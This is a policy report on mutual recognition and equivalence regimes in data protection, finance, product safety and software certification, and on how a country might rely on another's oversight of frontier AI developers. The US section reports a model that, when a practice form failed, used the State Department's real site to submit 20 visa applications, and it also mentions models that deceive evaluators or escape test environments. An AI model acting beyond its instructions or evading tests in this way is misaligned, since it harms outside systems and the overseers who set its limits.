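One such shift came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. The EU decision had relied on the opposite rule. A month later, EDPB chair Anu Talus wrote to the Commission, noting that the EU decision refers explicitly to the FTC's independence and to the limits on removing its commissioners. Talus asked the Commission to assess whether the framework still works (*US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus, 2026). By noyb's count, the EU decision relies on the FTC 259 times.

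EU and US officials told a conference in November 2026 that the ruling did not threaten the framework. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that other complaint procedures resolve most disputes before they reach the agency (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the judgment chiefly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

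Both points are accurate, but they leave out independence, which Article 45 requires the Commission to consider separately. Max Noll argues in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) that independence is a precondition for an adequacy decision. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that data protection authorities inside the EU must be independent of government even when they supervise only private companies. An FTC commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will falls far short of that standard. Even if the FTC has brought every case it should have, it may still be open to pressure in future cases.

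*Slaughter* does less damage to the Data Protection Review Court. A 2026 opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the claim that the ruling undoes the court too. Noll's reason is that the Supreme Court objected to Congress limiting the president's control over the executive, whereas the review court's protection comes from a president's own order, which under US law can bind the executive until a president publicly repeals it. He suggests that Trump could restore the FTC's independence for European data in the same way, but thinks this is unlikely, since the Democrats whom Trump removed from the intelligence oversight bodies say their removal violated that order.

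The framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. The Commission described its assessment of *Slaughter* as "ongoing", and Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a new complaint based on that case. Latombe's appeal was pending at the Court of Justice. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, reported in May that observers expected a hearing at the end of the year at the earliest. The court may rule on the appeal without settling the FTC question, because Latombe's case concerns the decision as it stood in 2023.

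### Who checks the Commission's findings

The American adequacy decisions attracted campaigners and litigation, but most others have had much less scrutiny. Lynskey and colleagues set out to examine them all. They read 11 decisions that predate the GDPR and four that followed it, along with the opinions of the EDPB and its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party.

They found that outside experts used to take part earlier and more directly. The Working Party put questions to the privacy commissioner in New Zealand and to the authorities in Uruguay. When Israel applied, the Working Party listed the points that needed reform, received a long report in reply and asked for further clarification. The EDPB now mostly works from documents the Commission gives it, often after the Commission and the foreign government have announced their agreement. It said "a number of concerns" remained about Japan,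 but the Commission still recognised Japan.

The experts' role in reviews has shrunk further. In January 2024, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, the Commission published a review of the 11 older decisions and concluded that all of them should stand. It did not formally ask the EDPB for an opinion, apparently because it read the GDPR as requiring one only when a country might lose its status. That reading is convenient for the Commission, but it excludes outside experts when they would be most useful, which is when the Commission has overlooked a reason for concern. The study also found that gaps the Working Party had identified were still open. In 2001 the Working Party had asked for contractual or similar safeguards before anyone in Canada passed Europeans' data on to a third country. In 2024 Canadian law still required only transparency about such transfers, although the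 Court of Justice had since raised the EU's standard.

Lynskey and colleagues worked mainly from official documents, so they cannot show harm to anyone's data. They also acknowledge that all 11 countries had reformed their laws to some extent. Their evidence is stronger on procedure. It shows that the same institution negotiates a decision and decides whether it is still justified. Saluste adds that no member of the World Trade Organization, including the EU, has notified it of an adequacy decision, so trading partners have not examined these decisions there either.

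### Equivalence in finance

Financial equivalence starts from the same idea but applies to one activity at a time, so one country can hold several decisions. Spatti's *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* traces it through five EU laws from 2009 to 2014, which cover credit rating agencies, investment funds, derivatives and securities markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives technical advice and the Commission decides.

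The Commission tests for binding rules, effective supervision and comparable results. The last test leaves it a good deal of room for judgement, as two of its decisions on clearing houses show.

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a financial trade and covers the loss if one of them defaults, so its failure could spread through the whole market. The Commission recognised Singapore's rules for clearing houses in 2014. Although American rules had inspired Singapore's, the Commission did not recognise the US derivatives regulator's regime until March 2016, and then only for clearing houses that met extra conditions, such as on collateral. Spatti attributes the difference to proportionality, because the US market is far larger and a failure there could do more damage in Europe. She adds that only one of the EU's financial laws expressly provides for proportionality, and that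 the Commission can use it to extract more from countries reluctant to meet its demands. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a condition is meant to limit risk or to gain leverage in negotiations.

Once the Commission has recognised a country, monitoring relies on memoranda of understanding between ESMA and the foreign supervisor. These set out how the two will cooperate, but they are not treaties and create no legal obligations, so they do not make up for ESMA's lack of inspection powers abroad.

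The EU has since decided that home supervision is not enough for the most important foreign clearing houses. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2099, ESMA sorts foreign clearing houses by their importance to the EU's financial stability. The less important ones can still operate largely under home supervision. Those it considers systemically important must meet core EU requirements and are subject to ESMA's own investigations and on-site inspections. In September 2020 it put two London clearing houses, LCH and ICE Clear Europe, in the second group. The EU wanted to oversee these firms directly because their failure could hurt it badly, not because the UK's rules were weak. The UK was still applying the EU's own rules, and did so until it left the single market at the end of that year.

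The best-known example of equivalence as a political tool is the Commission's treatment of Switzerland's stock exchanges. In 2019 it let its recognition of them lapse, which observers saw as retaliation because Switzerland had not approved a framework agreement on its wider relations with the EU. Spatti cites the case as evidence that the Commission can use equivalence for purposes beyond financial stability. WTO rules on services limit this in principle, since a member must treat financial firms from different countries alike unless it has prudential reasons not to. In practice, the Commission does not have to give reasons for withdrawing recognition.

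### Substituted compliance

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, keeps more control when it accepts foreign rules. It set out its approach, called substituted compliance, in guidance in 2013. A foreign bank that deals in enough swaps with Americans has to register with the CFTC. (In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed and variable interest.) The bank can then meet some of the CFTC's requirements by following its home country's rules, if the CFTC has found those rules comparable. In December 2013 it made such findings for Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It compared the rules one group at a time, so a country's rules could be found comparable on risk management but not on part of the record-keeping.

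The foreign bank remains registered with the CFTC, which can still examine it. If the bank breaks its home country's rule, the CFTC can treat this as a breach of the American rule. California, New York and Illinois similarly accept a federal standard for AI developers but keep the power to punish breaches.

| | EU data adequacy | EU financial equivalence | US substituted compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
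| What the host compares | Foreign law and practice as a whole, or for one sector | The results of rules and supervision, for one activity | One group of rules at a time |
| Who can inspect the foreign firm | Its home regulator | Its home regulator, and ESMA for systemically important clearing houses | Its home regulator and the CFTC |
| Who acts if the firm breaks home rules | Its home regulator | Its home regulator | Its home regulator or the CFTC |

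Substituted compliance costs the host more, since the CFTC needs staff who understand foreign rules and can examine foreign banks. It also works only if the home state cooperates. For years, US inspectors had a legal right to inspect Chinese audit firms, but China refused them access. If a firm depends on a licence from the host, however, the host can respond to obstruction by suspending that firm instead of withdrawing recognition from the entire country.

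### Applying these models to frontier AI

Suppose country B is deciding whether A's oversight of Larch, the hypothetical developer, is equivalent to its own, as in the "AI adequacy" decisions that some writers have proposed. B's officials would probably start with A's AI safety statute and Larch's compliance record. The Schrems cases suggest that they should look just as hard at whether A's government can order Larch to set aside a safety commitment for a military customer, or forbid Larch to tell B about a dangerous capability. If it can do either, Larch's compliance with A's safety law should reassure B less.

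Independence would be an awkward criterion for AI. A regulator who answers to ministers may find it hard to delay a model that they regard as a national asset, which is a reason for B to insist on independence. But a strict test like the GDPR's would rule out many governments, and the EU's own arrangements might not pass. Its AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body that also promotes European industry. If the EU demanded that A's AI regulator be free from political control, A could fairly object, as American critics did about surveillance, that the EU was holding others to a standard it may not meet itself.

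B would also have to consider who could challenge a bad decision. Both US adequacy decisions were struck down because a private citizen had a right to data protection, a regulator to complain to and a route to a court that reviewed the Commission strictly. People affected by frontier AI have few similar means of challenge. Those in B who face a small extra risk of a cyberattack cannot point to their own data that Larch mishandled, and they may never learn that A's auditors missed something. In this respect AI is closer to finance, where the Commission's discretion has met much less resistance. B could make up for this by giving its AI regulator the power to refer a recognition decision to the courts, as national data protection authorities can in the EU.

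Recognition takes comparatively little work to grant, because the host reviews the other jurisdiction's laws and institutions and leaves continuing supervision to its authorities. Correcting a mistake has taken much longer. Safe Harbor lasted 15 years, including more than two after Snowden's revelations, and companies kept transferring data under standard contracts after each annulment. A frontier developer might release several generations of models between the first sign of trouble and a final judgment, so the host would need the power to pause recognition while it investigates.

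The US decisions are also mixed evidence of how strict a host would be with a powerful home state. The Commission was more demanding towards the United States than towards Singapore on clearing houses. On data, Spatti concludes that economic considerations led it to accept guarantees that were not always strict. European companies depended on American cloud services, and cutting off data transfers would have hurt them immediately. If they come to depend similarly on American AI models, the Commission would probably face the same pressure to approve. An expiry date would help by forcing a new review, although the Swiss case shows that a host can also use it to demand something unrelated. B could reduce that risk by publishing its criteria in advance and requiring an outside opinion before any renewal or lapse.

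Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which makes it easier for a host to keep some direct oversight. No European authority could inspect all 3,700 participants in the Data Privacy Framework, so the EU has little choice but to rely on American supervision of them. B could follow the EU's approach to clearing houses, accepting A's supervision of smaller developers while keeping the right to examine Larch directly. B would still need a few people able to do this, and A would have to let them in.

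## What have product-safety agreements achieved?

Mutual recognition agreements for products require less of a host country than equivalence decisions do, since the host accepts foreign tests but keeps its own rules, yet they have still proved hard to put into practice. In 1998 the United States and the EU (then acting through the European Community) signed an agreement covering six kinds of product. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that only two of its six parts were working by 2016, and that these covered a fifth of the trade the agreement was expected to cover. The part on medicines factories came into use in 2017, when regulators began to approve one another's inspectorates individually. In software security, about 30 countries accept one another's certificates, but in 2014 they lowered the maximum depth of testing for which they do so.

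Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements, most often covering telecoms equipment, electronic goods and medicines factories. Governments rarely report on how these agreements work, so a signed agreement is poor evidence that anyone uses it. The 1998 agreement is unusually well documented.

### How a mutual recognition agreement runs

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States sets out common procedures in a general framework. Six annexes name the laws, products and authorities for each sector.

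Suppose a French laboratory wants to test radios for the American market. The framework takes it through these steps:

1. A French authority named in the annex satisfies itself that the laboratory can test against American rules, and nominates it.
2. The United States has 60 days to confirm or oppose the nomination. An objection needs documented evidence about the laboratory's competence or compliance, and the joint committee can then order a check.
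3. Once the laboratory is on the list, the French authority audits it regularly. American officials can take part in an audit only if both sides consent.
4. If the United States later doubts the laboratory, it explains why in writing, and the laboratory gets a chance to answer.

Each side has one vote on the joint committee, which decides unanimously, so either side can block a new laboratory. But if the committees cannot agree within about 20 days on whether to suspend a laboratory, it loses its status at the request of the side that complained. The importing country still has to accept the laboratory's earlier results, unless its regulator decides otherwise for reasons such as health or safety.

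Under the safeguard clause, a regulator that finds a product dangerous or in breach of its rules can ban it, recall it or stop imports immediately, but must give the other side its reasons within 15 days. The European Community and United States also agreed that neither had to accept test results from a third country just because the other did. This stops one country's poor decision about a laboratory from spreading through a chain of agreements.

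The framework protects the importing country well once that country knows about a problem. But the importing country relies largely on the exporting country to discover problems, because the exporting country's officials choose and audit the laboratories. An American regulator might have to rely on a French ministry's assurances about a private laboratory that no American official had visited.

### The 1998 agreement, annex by annex

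| Annex | What each side agreed to accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Test reports and certificates | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Test reports and certificates | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Tests by approved laboratories | EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Recreational craft | Certificates for boats | Inactive since 2006 |
| Medicines manufacturing | Factory inspection reports | Never fully implemented, and revised in 2017 |
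| Medical devices | Reports on manufacturers' quality systems and on some products | Did not work |

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device neither causes harmful radio interference nor stops working because of it. The joint committee spent most of its time on the electromagnetic compatibility and telecoms annexes. Of the 30 decisions in the US trade representative's list, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, 26 add or remove test bodies under one or both annexes.

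Several things made these two annexes easier. Laboratories measure a radio's emissions with instruments and can repeat each other's measurements. A wrong result usually means interference, which engineers can trace and correct. The US communications regulator was also starting to let private bodies certify equipment at home, so it did not have to trust foreign bodies with a task it reserved for itself. Correia de Brito and colleagues add that manufacturers in these sectors depend on international supply chains and lose money when approvals take time.

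The telecoms annex soon became less useful to American exporters because, from 2000, the EU let manufacturers of most telecoms equipment declare for themselves that their products met its rules. Many therefore no longer needed a recognised laboratory. So one side can make an agreement less useful by relaxing its own requirements.

The electrical safety annex went badly from the start. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical products used at work to be approved by a laboratory it recognises. Under the annex, a European authority would send OSHA a full assessment of a laboratory, prepared under OSHA's procedures. OSHA would rely on that authority for the on-site visits and normally decide on recognition within 120 business days.

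OSHA did not rely on the European visits. In January 2003 the EU suspended its side of the annex. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) cites European products' loss of the market access that the annex promised and the United States' failure to maintain the legal authority to carry it out, in particular for OSHA to rely on visits by European authorities. The annex had committed OSHA only to "consider regulatory and legislative changes", so the United States signed before its regulator had settled whether it could do what the agreement required.

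American interests also had little reason to press OSHA. Manufacturers could already declare these products safe themselves in the EU. Under the annex, European authorities would accept an American laboratory's report if someone challenged a product. That was worth much less than access to a market that required outside approval. The European Commission later asked the United States to accept manufacturers' declarations too, but OSHA refused in 2010.

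The negotiators had tried to create pressure by linking sectors. The telecoms and electromagnetic annexes could begin full operation only after a representative number of laboratories had been accepted under the electrical safety annex. This probably suited the EU, which could hold back progress in one sector until OSHA acted in another. But the joint committee's second decision amended the transitional arrangements for both annexes, and the committee then began listing test bodies for them. USTR's list includes no decision approving a laboratory for electrical safety, so the condition was evidently not enforced.

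Medical devices raised a similar difficulty. In the EU, notified bodies, most of them private, check riskier devices, while in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them itself. The annex covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations, according to the FDA notice in the Federal Register (1998). The FDA would have had to accept some of these reports and evaluations from European notified bodies while remaining answerable to Congress for any device that injured Americans. The two sides amended the annex at least once, but it still did not work.

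Trade officials could promise recognition, but OSHA and the FDA had to carry it out and were responsible for the result. Neither agency badly needed anything the agreement offered. If country B signed a treaty on AI audits with country A, B's AI regulator would be in the same position. B would do better to have that regulator negotiate the treaty and decide beforehand what evidence about A's auditors it would accept.

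### Medicines factories

Governments inspect medicine factories because testing a sample of finished pills can miss contamination or poor record-keeping. Inspectors check compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on premises, equipment, staff and records. In the 1998 annex, the EU and the United States planned to exchange inspection reports and normally accept each other's conclusions. Government inspectorates write these reports, so the FDA would be relying on bodies much like itself.

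The annex defined two systems as equivalent if they were comparable enough for one side's inspection reports to show whether a factory met the other's requirements. An inspectorate also needed "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance". The European Community and United States gave themselves three years to assess each other through shared reports, joint training and joint inspections. They never fully implemented the annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

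The regulators kept cooperating through pilot projects and resumed the assessments in 2014. A trade article, *MRA*, reports that the UK's medicines regulator agreed in 2015 to lead the EU's team. In June 2017 the EU found the FDA equivalent. The FDA had more work to do because it judged each EU country's inspectorate separately.

The revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017, when the FDA accepted inspectorates in eight countries. The remaining 20 followed in small groups. Germany, the EU's largest economy, came second to last in June 2019, and Slovakia completed the list on 11 July. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the FDA needed five years for all 28. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* reports that the negotiators had agreed the pact could end if the FDA had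 not finished by 15 July 2019.

The two sides also left the harder products for later. As of June 2026:

- The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and immunological products for animals.
- Human vaccines and medicines made from plasma wait for a decision by the joint committee.
- Medicines still in trials and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, are outside it.
- Medicines for animals came in from May 2023, after a separate set of assessments that the FDA finished in May 2026.

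Recognition now reduces duplicate work. EU countries do not repeat FDA inspections in the United States, and the FDA should not repeat those of recognised European inspectorates. Companies importing human medicines into the EU can stop retesting them if the manufacturer has already done the controls in the United States. This exemption began only on the day the last EU country was recognised. Both sides keep the right to inspect any factory at any time, and each still decides for itself whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell.

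Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, such as an inspection of a factory in India. EMA describes this reliance as voluntary, with a risk assessment in each case. The EU took this step eight years after it recognised the FDA's inspections within the United States.

Recognition covers particular authorities under a particular treaty. The UK's inspectorate was one of the first eight the FDA accepted, as JD Supra reported, but the UK needed its own agreement after it left the EU. The FDA now has separate agreements with the UK and Switzerland, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* page.

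For AI, the nearest equivalent to a factory inspection is a visit to check how a developer protects its model weights and follows its own safety procedures. B's regulator could accompany A's inspectors to Larch's offices, compare reports on the same evidence, and begin to rely on A's visits if the two teams agreed often enough. It could still decide for itself whether Larch may release a model in B.

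There would be far fewer than 28 regulators, but their inexperience would be the larger obstacle. A medicines inspectorate visits many factories and soon builds a record that others can judge, whereas a new AI regulator might oversee three or four developers and need several years to show any pattern of performance. Joint inspections from the beginning would help B learn how A's staff work before A had much of a record.

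### Software security and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 1998, is the closest precedent for governments accepting one another's evaluations of software. Government agencies signed it, and its text states that it is not legally binding.

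About 30 countries take part. Roughly half, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and India, run schemes that issue certificates. The others only accept certificates. The UK joined this second group when it stopped certifying products itself. China and Russia are not members.

A company that wants a certificate first describes its product's security features and the threats they should resist. It then pays a laboratory licensed by the national scheme to test the product. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. That body is usually part of the state. In the United States it is the National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs.

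The standard has seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how many security features it has. At level 2 the evaluators test the security functions, study the general design and look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At level 4 they also study the detailed design and part of the source code, and consider somewhat more capable attackers. At the top levels they also use mathematical methods to show that the design is correct.

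Members check one another's schemes before relying on them. When a country wants to start issuing recognised certificates, experts from other members observe its certification body during real evaluations, a procedure called shadow certification. Members reassess the body about every five years. As with medicines inspectorates, they examine how the foreign body works and do not repeat its evaluations.

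The exception for national security is broad. A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its law, or for any use that involves classified information. Recognition also does not oblige a government to buy the product. For its national security systems, the United States generally wants products, including those certified abroad, to be evaluated against requirements that its own scheme has approved.

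Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. The version of the arrangement that took effect that September limits recognition to level 2, unless the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, in which case it can include work up to level 4. Governments, laboratories and manufacturers write these profiles together, and each sets out requirements and tests for one type of product, such as network devices or disk encryption. Members allowed a three-year transition, and a country can still carry out deeper evaluations for its own purposes.

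Agencies did not trust each other's deeper evaluations because these depend more on the evaluators' judgement. Two competent laboratories testing a firewall at level 2 will do much the same things. At level 4, the outcome depends on which parts of the code the evaluators read, what attacks they think of and how long they persist. If they find nothing, the product may be sound or they may have missed something. A foreign agency cannot easily tell which, because it normally gets the certificate and a public report but not the laboratory's detailed notes, which contain the manufacturer's secrets and possible ways to attack the product.

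Distrust was only part of the reason. American officials had argued for years that higher-level evaluations were slow, expensive and inconsistent. In 2012 the members said they wanted evaluations to be comparable, reproducible and cost-effective, without long delays before products reached the market. Shared profiles serve that aim because they specify which tests the laboratory should run. But they take a long time to agree on and cover relatively few kinds of product.

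A group of European countries went much further for smart cards and some similar hardware, recognising one another's certificates up to the highest level under a separate agreement. Their specialists met regularly to compare attack methods and agree how to rate them, and only countries whose schemes had passed an assessment for that type of product could issue such certificates. Since February 2025 the EU has been replacing this agreement with a common certification scheme under EU law. This depth of recognition depended on a narrow range of products and years of joint work among specialists who shared sensitive material.

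Even deep testing can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that a software library in widely used security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced weak encryption keys. Some of the affected products had been certified above level 4. The flaw reached about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on them. Repeating the same evaluation in another country might not have found the problem, so this case is better evidence for publishing results and letting outsiders test than for duplicating every check.

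Larch's evidence would divide in a similar way. If A and B agreed on a fixed set of questions about computer attacks, how to run the model and how to score its answers, B could accept A's result with few doubts. A month-long attempt by experts to defeat Larch's safeguards is more like an evaluation at level 4 or above. To accept a report that the experts failed, B would need access to sensitive methods, or long experience working with A's testers, as the European smart-card specialists had.

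If Larch retrained its model often, B would also need a rule for updates. Under the Common Criteria, a manufacturer can extend a certificate to a new version if the changes are minor, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Minor and major changes would be much harder to tell apart in a frontier model than in a smart card.

### Accreditation networks and ISO/IEC 42001

Many test results and certificates are accepted abroad without a treaty between governments. This relies on accreditation, in which one organisation assesses whether another is competent to test or certify. Most countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or DAkkS in Germany. These bodies assess laboratories and certifiers against international standards, and they also assess one another.

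Until the end of 2025, two international networks organised the mutual recognition of accreditations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both in January 2026. Its members are meant to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, provided that teams from other accreditation bodies have assessed those members and continue to do so. A company in Brazil can then have some confidence in a certificate from a Korean certifier it has never heard of.

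Governments can build on these networks, but they do not have to accept the results. In the 1998 agreement, the two sides used international laboratory standards to choose which laboratories to nominate, and declared that meeting those standards was consistent with OSHA's requirements. OSHA still would not rely on the European visits. Accreditation gave it evidence that a laboratory was generally competent, but no control over what happened if the laboratory made a mistake.

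ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, extends this system to AI. It covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation can leave out those it can justify as unnecessary. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI.

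Frontier developers have started to obtain these certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it. ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman for this work, so a foreign customer could trace the certificate back through the network.

Suppose Larch showed B's regulator an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The regulator could reasonably conclude that an outside auditor had checked that, for the activities named on the certificate, Larch had procedures for managing AI risk and kept records of following them. It would also know that a recognised body supervised the certifier.

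It would learn almost nothing about whether Larch's latest model could help someone make a biological weapon. The standard has no test for dangerous capabilities and no threshold at which a company must stop. Larch sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor mainly checks whether Larch has a sound process and follows it, so a company with very permissive criteria could pass. The certificate is also unlikely to show whether a skilled thief could steal the model's weights, because information security has its own standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which also certifies a management system.

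Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also does not give a developer the legal benefit that an EU standard would under the AI Act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for the quality-management duties that apply to high-risk AI systems, because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses more on an organisation's own objectives than on the risks to health, safety and rights that the act covers.

B's regulator could still use the certificate to plan its work. It could ask for the scope of the certification, the list of controls that Larch left out and the auditor's findings, then spend its limited time on the model's capabilities and safeguards. It should be careful about relying on the certifier for more than that, because Larch chose and paid the certifier. Accreditation bodies check whether a certifier follows the standard for audits, so they could find nothing wrong with one that never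 examined a model.

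## Do the home states of leading developers have oversight others could rely on?

If private certificates reveal little about dangerous capabilities, a host regulator might turn to the developer's home government. In early December 2026 this would not have helped much with most frontier developers, which are American or Chinese. The US federal government relied on voluntary commitments and a demand for incident reports, with no stated penalty for noncompliance. China had binding rules for AI services offered to its public, but only guidance on the most dangerous capabilities. The EU had binding rules and a supervisor that could stop a release, but it had been enforcing them for only four months, and few leading developers are European.

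Two of the EU's conditions for foreign financial regimes, binding rules and effective supervision, are useful for comparing the three. Rules are binding if a developer that ignores them breaks the law. Supervision is effective if an authority can detect breaches and acts on them.

### The United States

American developers can choose whether to show the federal government a model before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The order that President Trump signed in June was much weaker. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech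 Times, 2026) explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access, but officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. In August officials met the largest developers to clear up confusion about the rules, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was not publishing them. Unless a host country can see the rules, it cannot compare them with its own law.

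On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, as does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

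On paper, the outside audit goes further than the EU's AI Act, but the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Six companies could hire six auditors who examine different things, and none of the four layers sends their reports to a regulator. Larch's accord audit might be excellent, but a foreign regulator would have to judge that for itself.

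The audits had also barely begun. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors could therefore start work before the standards they were meant to check existed.

Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its voluntary public commitments could face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it misled investors. The FTC is the obvious agency to bring a deception case, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the president's AI task force, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss its commissioners at will. A deception case would also hold a company only to what it had promised, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising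 less.

On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It came closer to imposing a duty that month. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

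The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents and repair the damage, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton cited the visa case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Since the task force was still considering this, the October statement looks more like an instruction backed by political pressure than a legal duty.

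Three federal agencies did publish useful guidance that month. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. Companies can use new channels to report these incidents and near misses (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The practices are voluntary, but another country could adopt the definition so that reports from both countries would describe the same kind of event.

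In November the task force moved away from threats. According to Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report, officials at a White House meeting urged agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for 12 months, so that companies would report more. The reasoning is sensible, since prosecutors and plaintiffs can use a candid report as evidence. Under this policy, a foreign regulator would probably get better information but have less reason to expect Washington to punish a breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

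No federal statute had filled the gap. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding duties in those areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The other sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a new law would normally need the president's signature. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge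 companies' AI compliance programmes. The guidance is not a new criminal statute, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

The federal government therefore fails the test of binding rules, although some states have them. Its supervision is harder to judge. Its testers have agreements with five leading developers, and the June directive that barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models showed that it can act forcefully when it sees a security threat. But Washington made these decisions case by case, which gives a foreign regulator no standard to assess and no assurance that it would do the same next time.

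### China

China has more binding AI law than the US federal government, but the law mostly deals with other risks. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a company may have to file its service with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label what the AI generates. Regulators can also inspect the algorithms, the training data and how people annotated it.

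Chinese regulators have real power over companies and have processed hundreds of filings. The assessments focus on prohibited political content, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and commercial rights, so a chatbot could pass and still help a skilled attacker break into a power grid.

The Chinese document that does cover such dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national standards committee TC260. It names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access to training. TC260 also released a guide on using AI agents securely in July 2026 and consulted on another for developing them in September. Neither is a mandatory standard. The state-backed Shanghai AI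 Lab requires tests for extreme risks before it releases a model, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), but that is the lab's own policy.

A second difficulty for foreign regulators is that China's binding rules may not cover models released only as open weights, which anyone can download and run. People outside China often use Chinese models in this form. Zhao points out that releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A company that published a model's weights and offered no service in mainland China might therefore not have to file the model. Country B would then have no oversight to rely on for the Chinese models its citizens were most likely to run, even if it trusted the Chinese regulator completely.

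### The EU and Mistral

The European Commission is the host regulator for OpenAI and the home regulator for Mistral, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known frontier developer. It applies the same law to both, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

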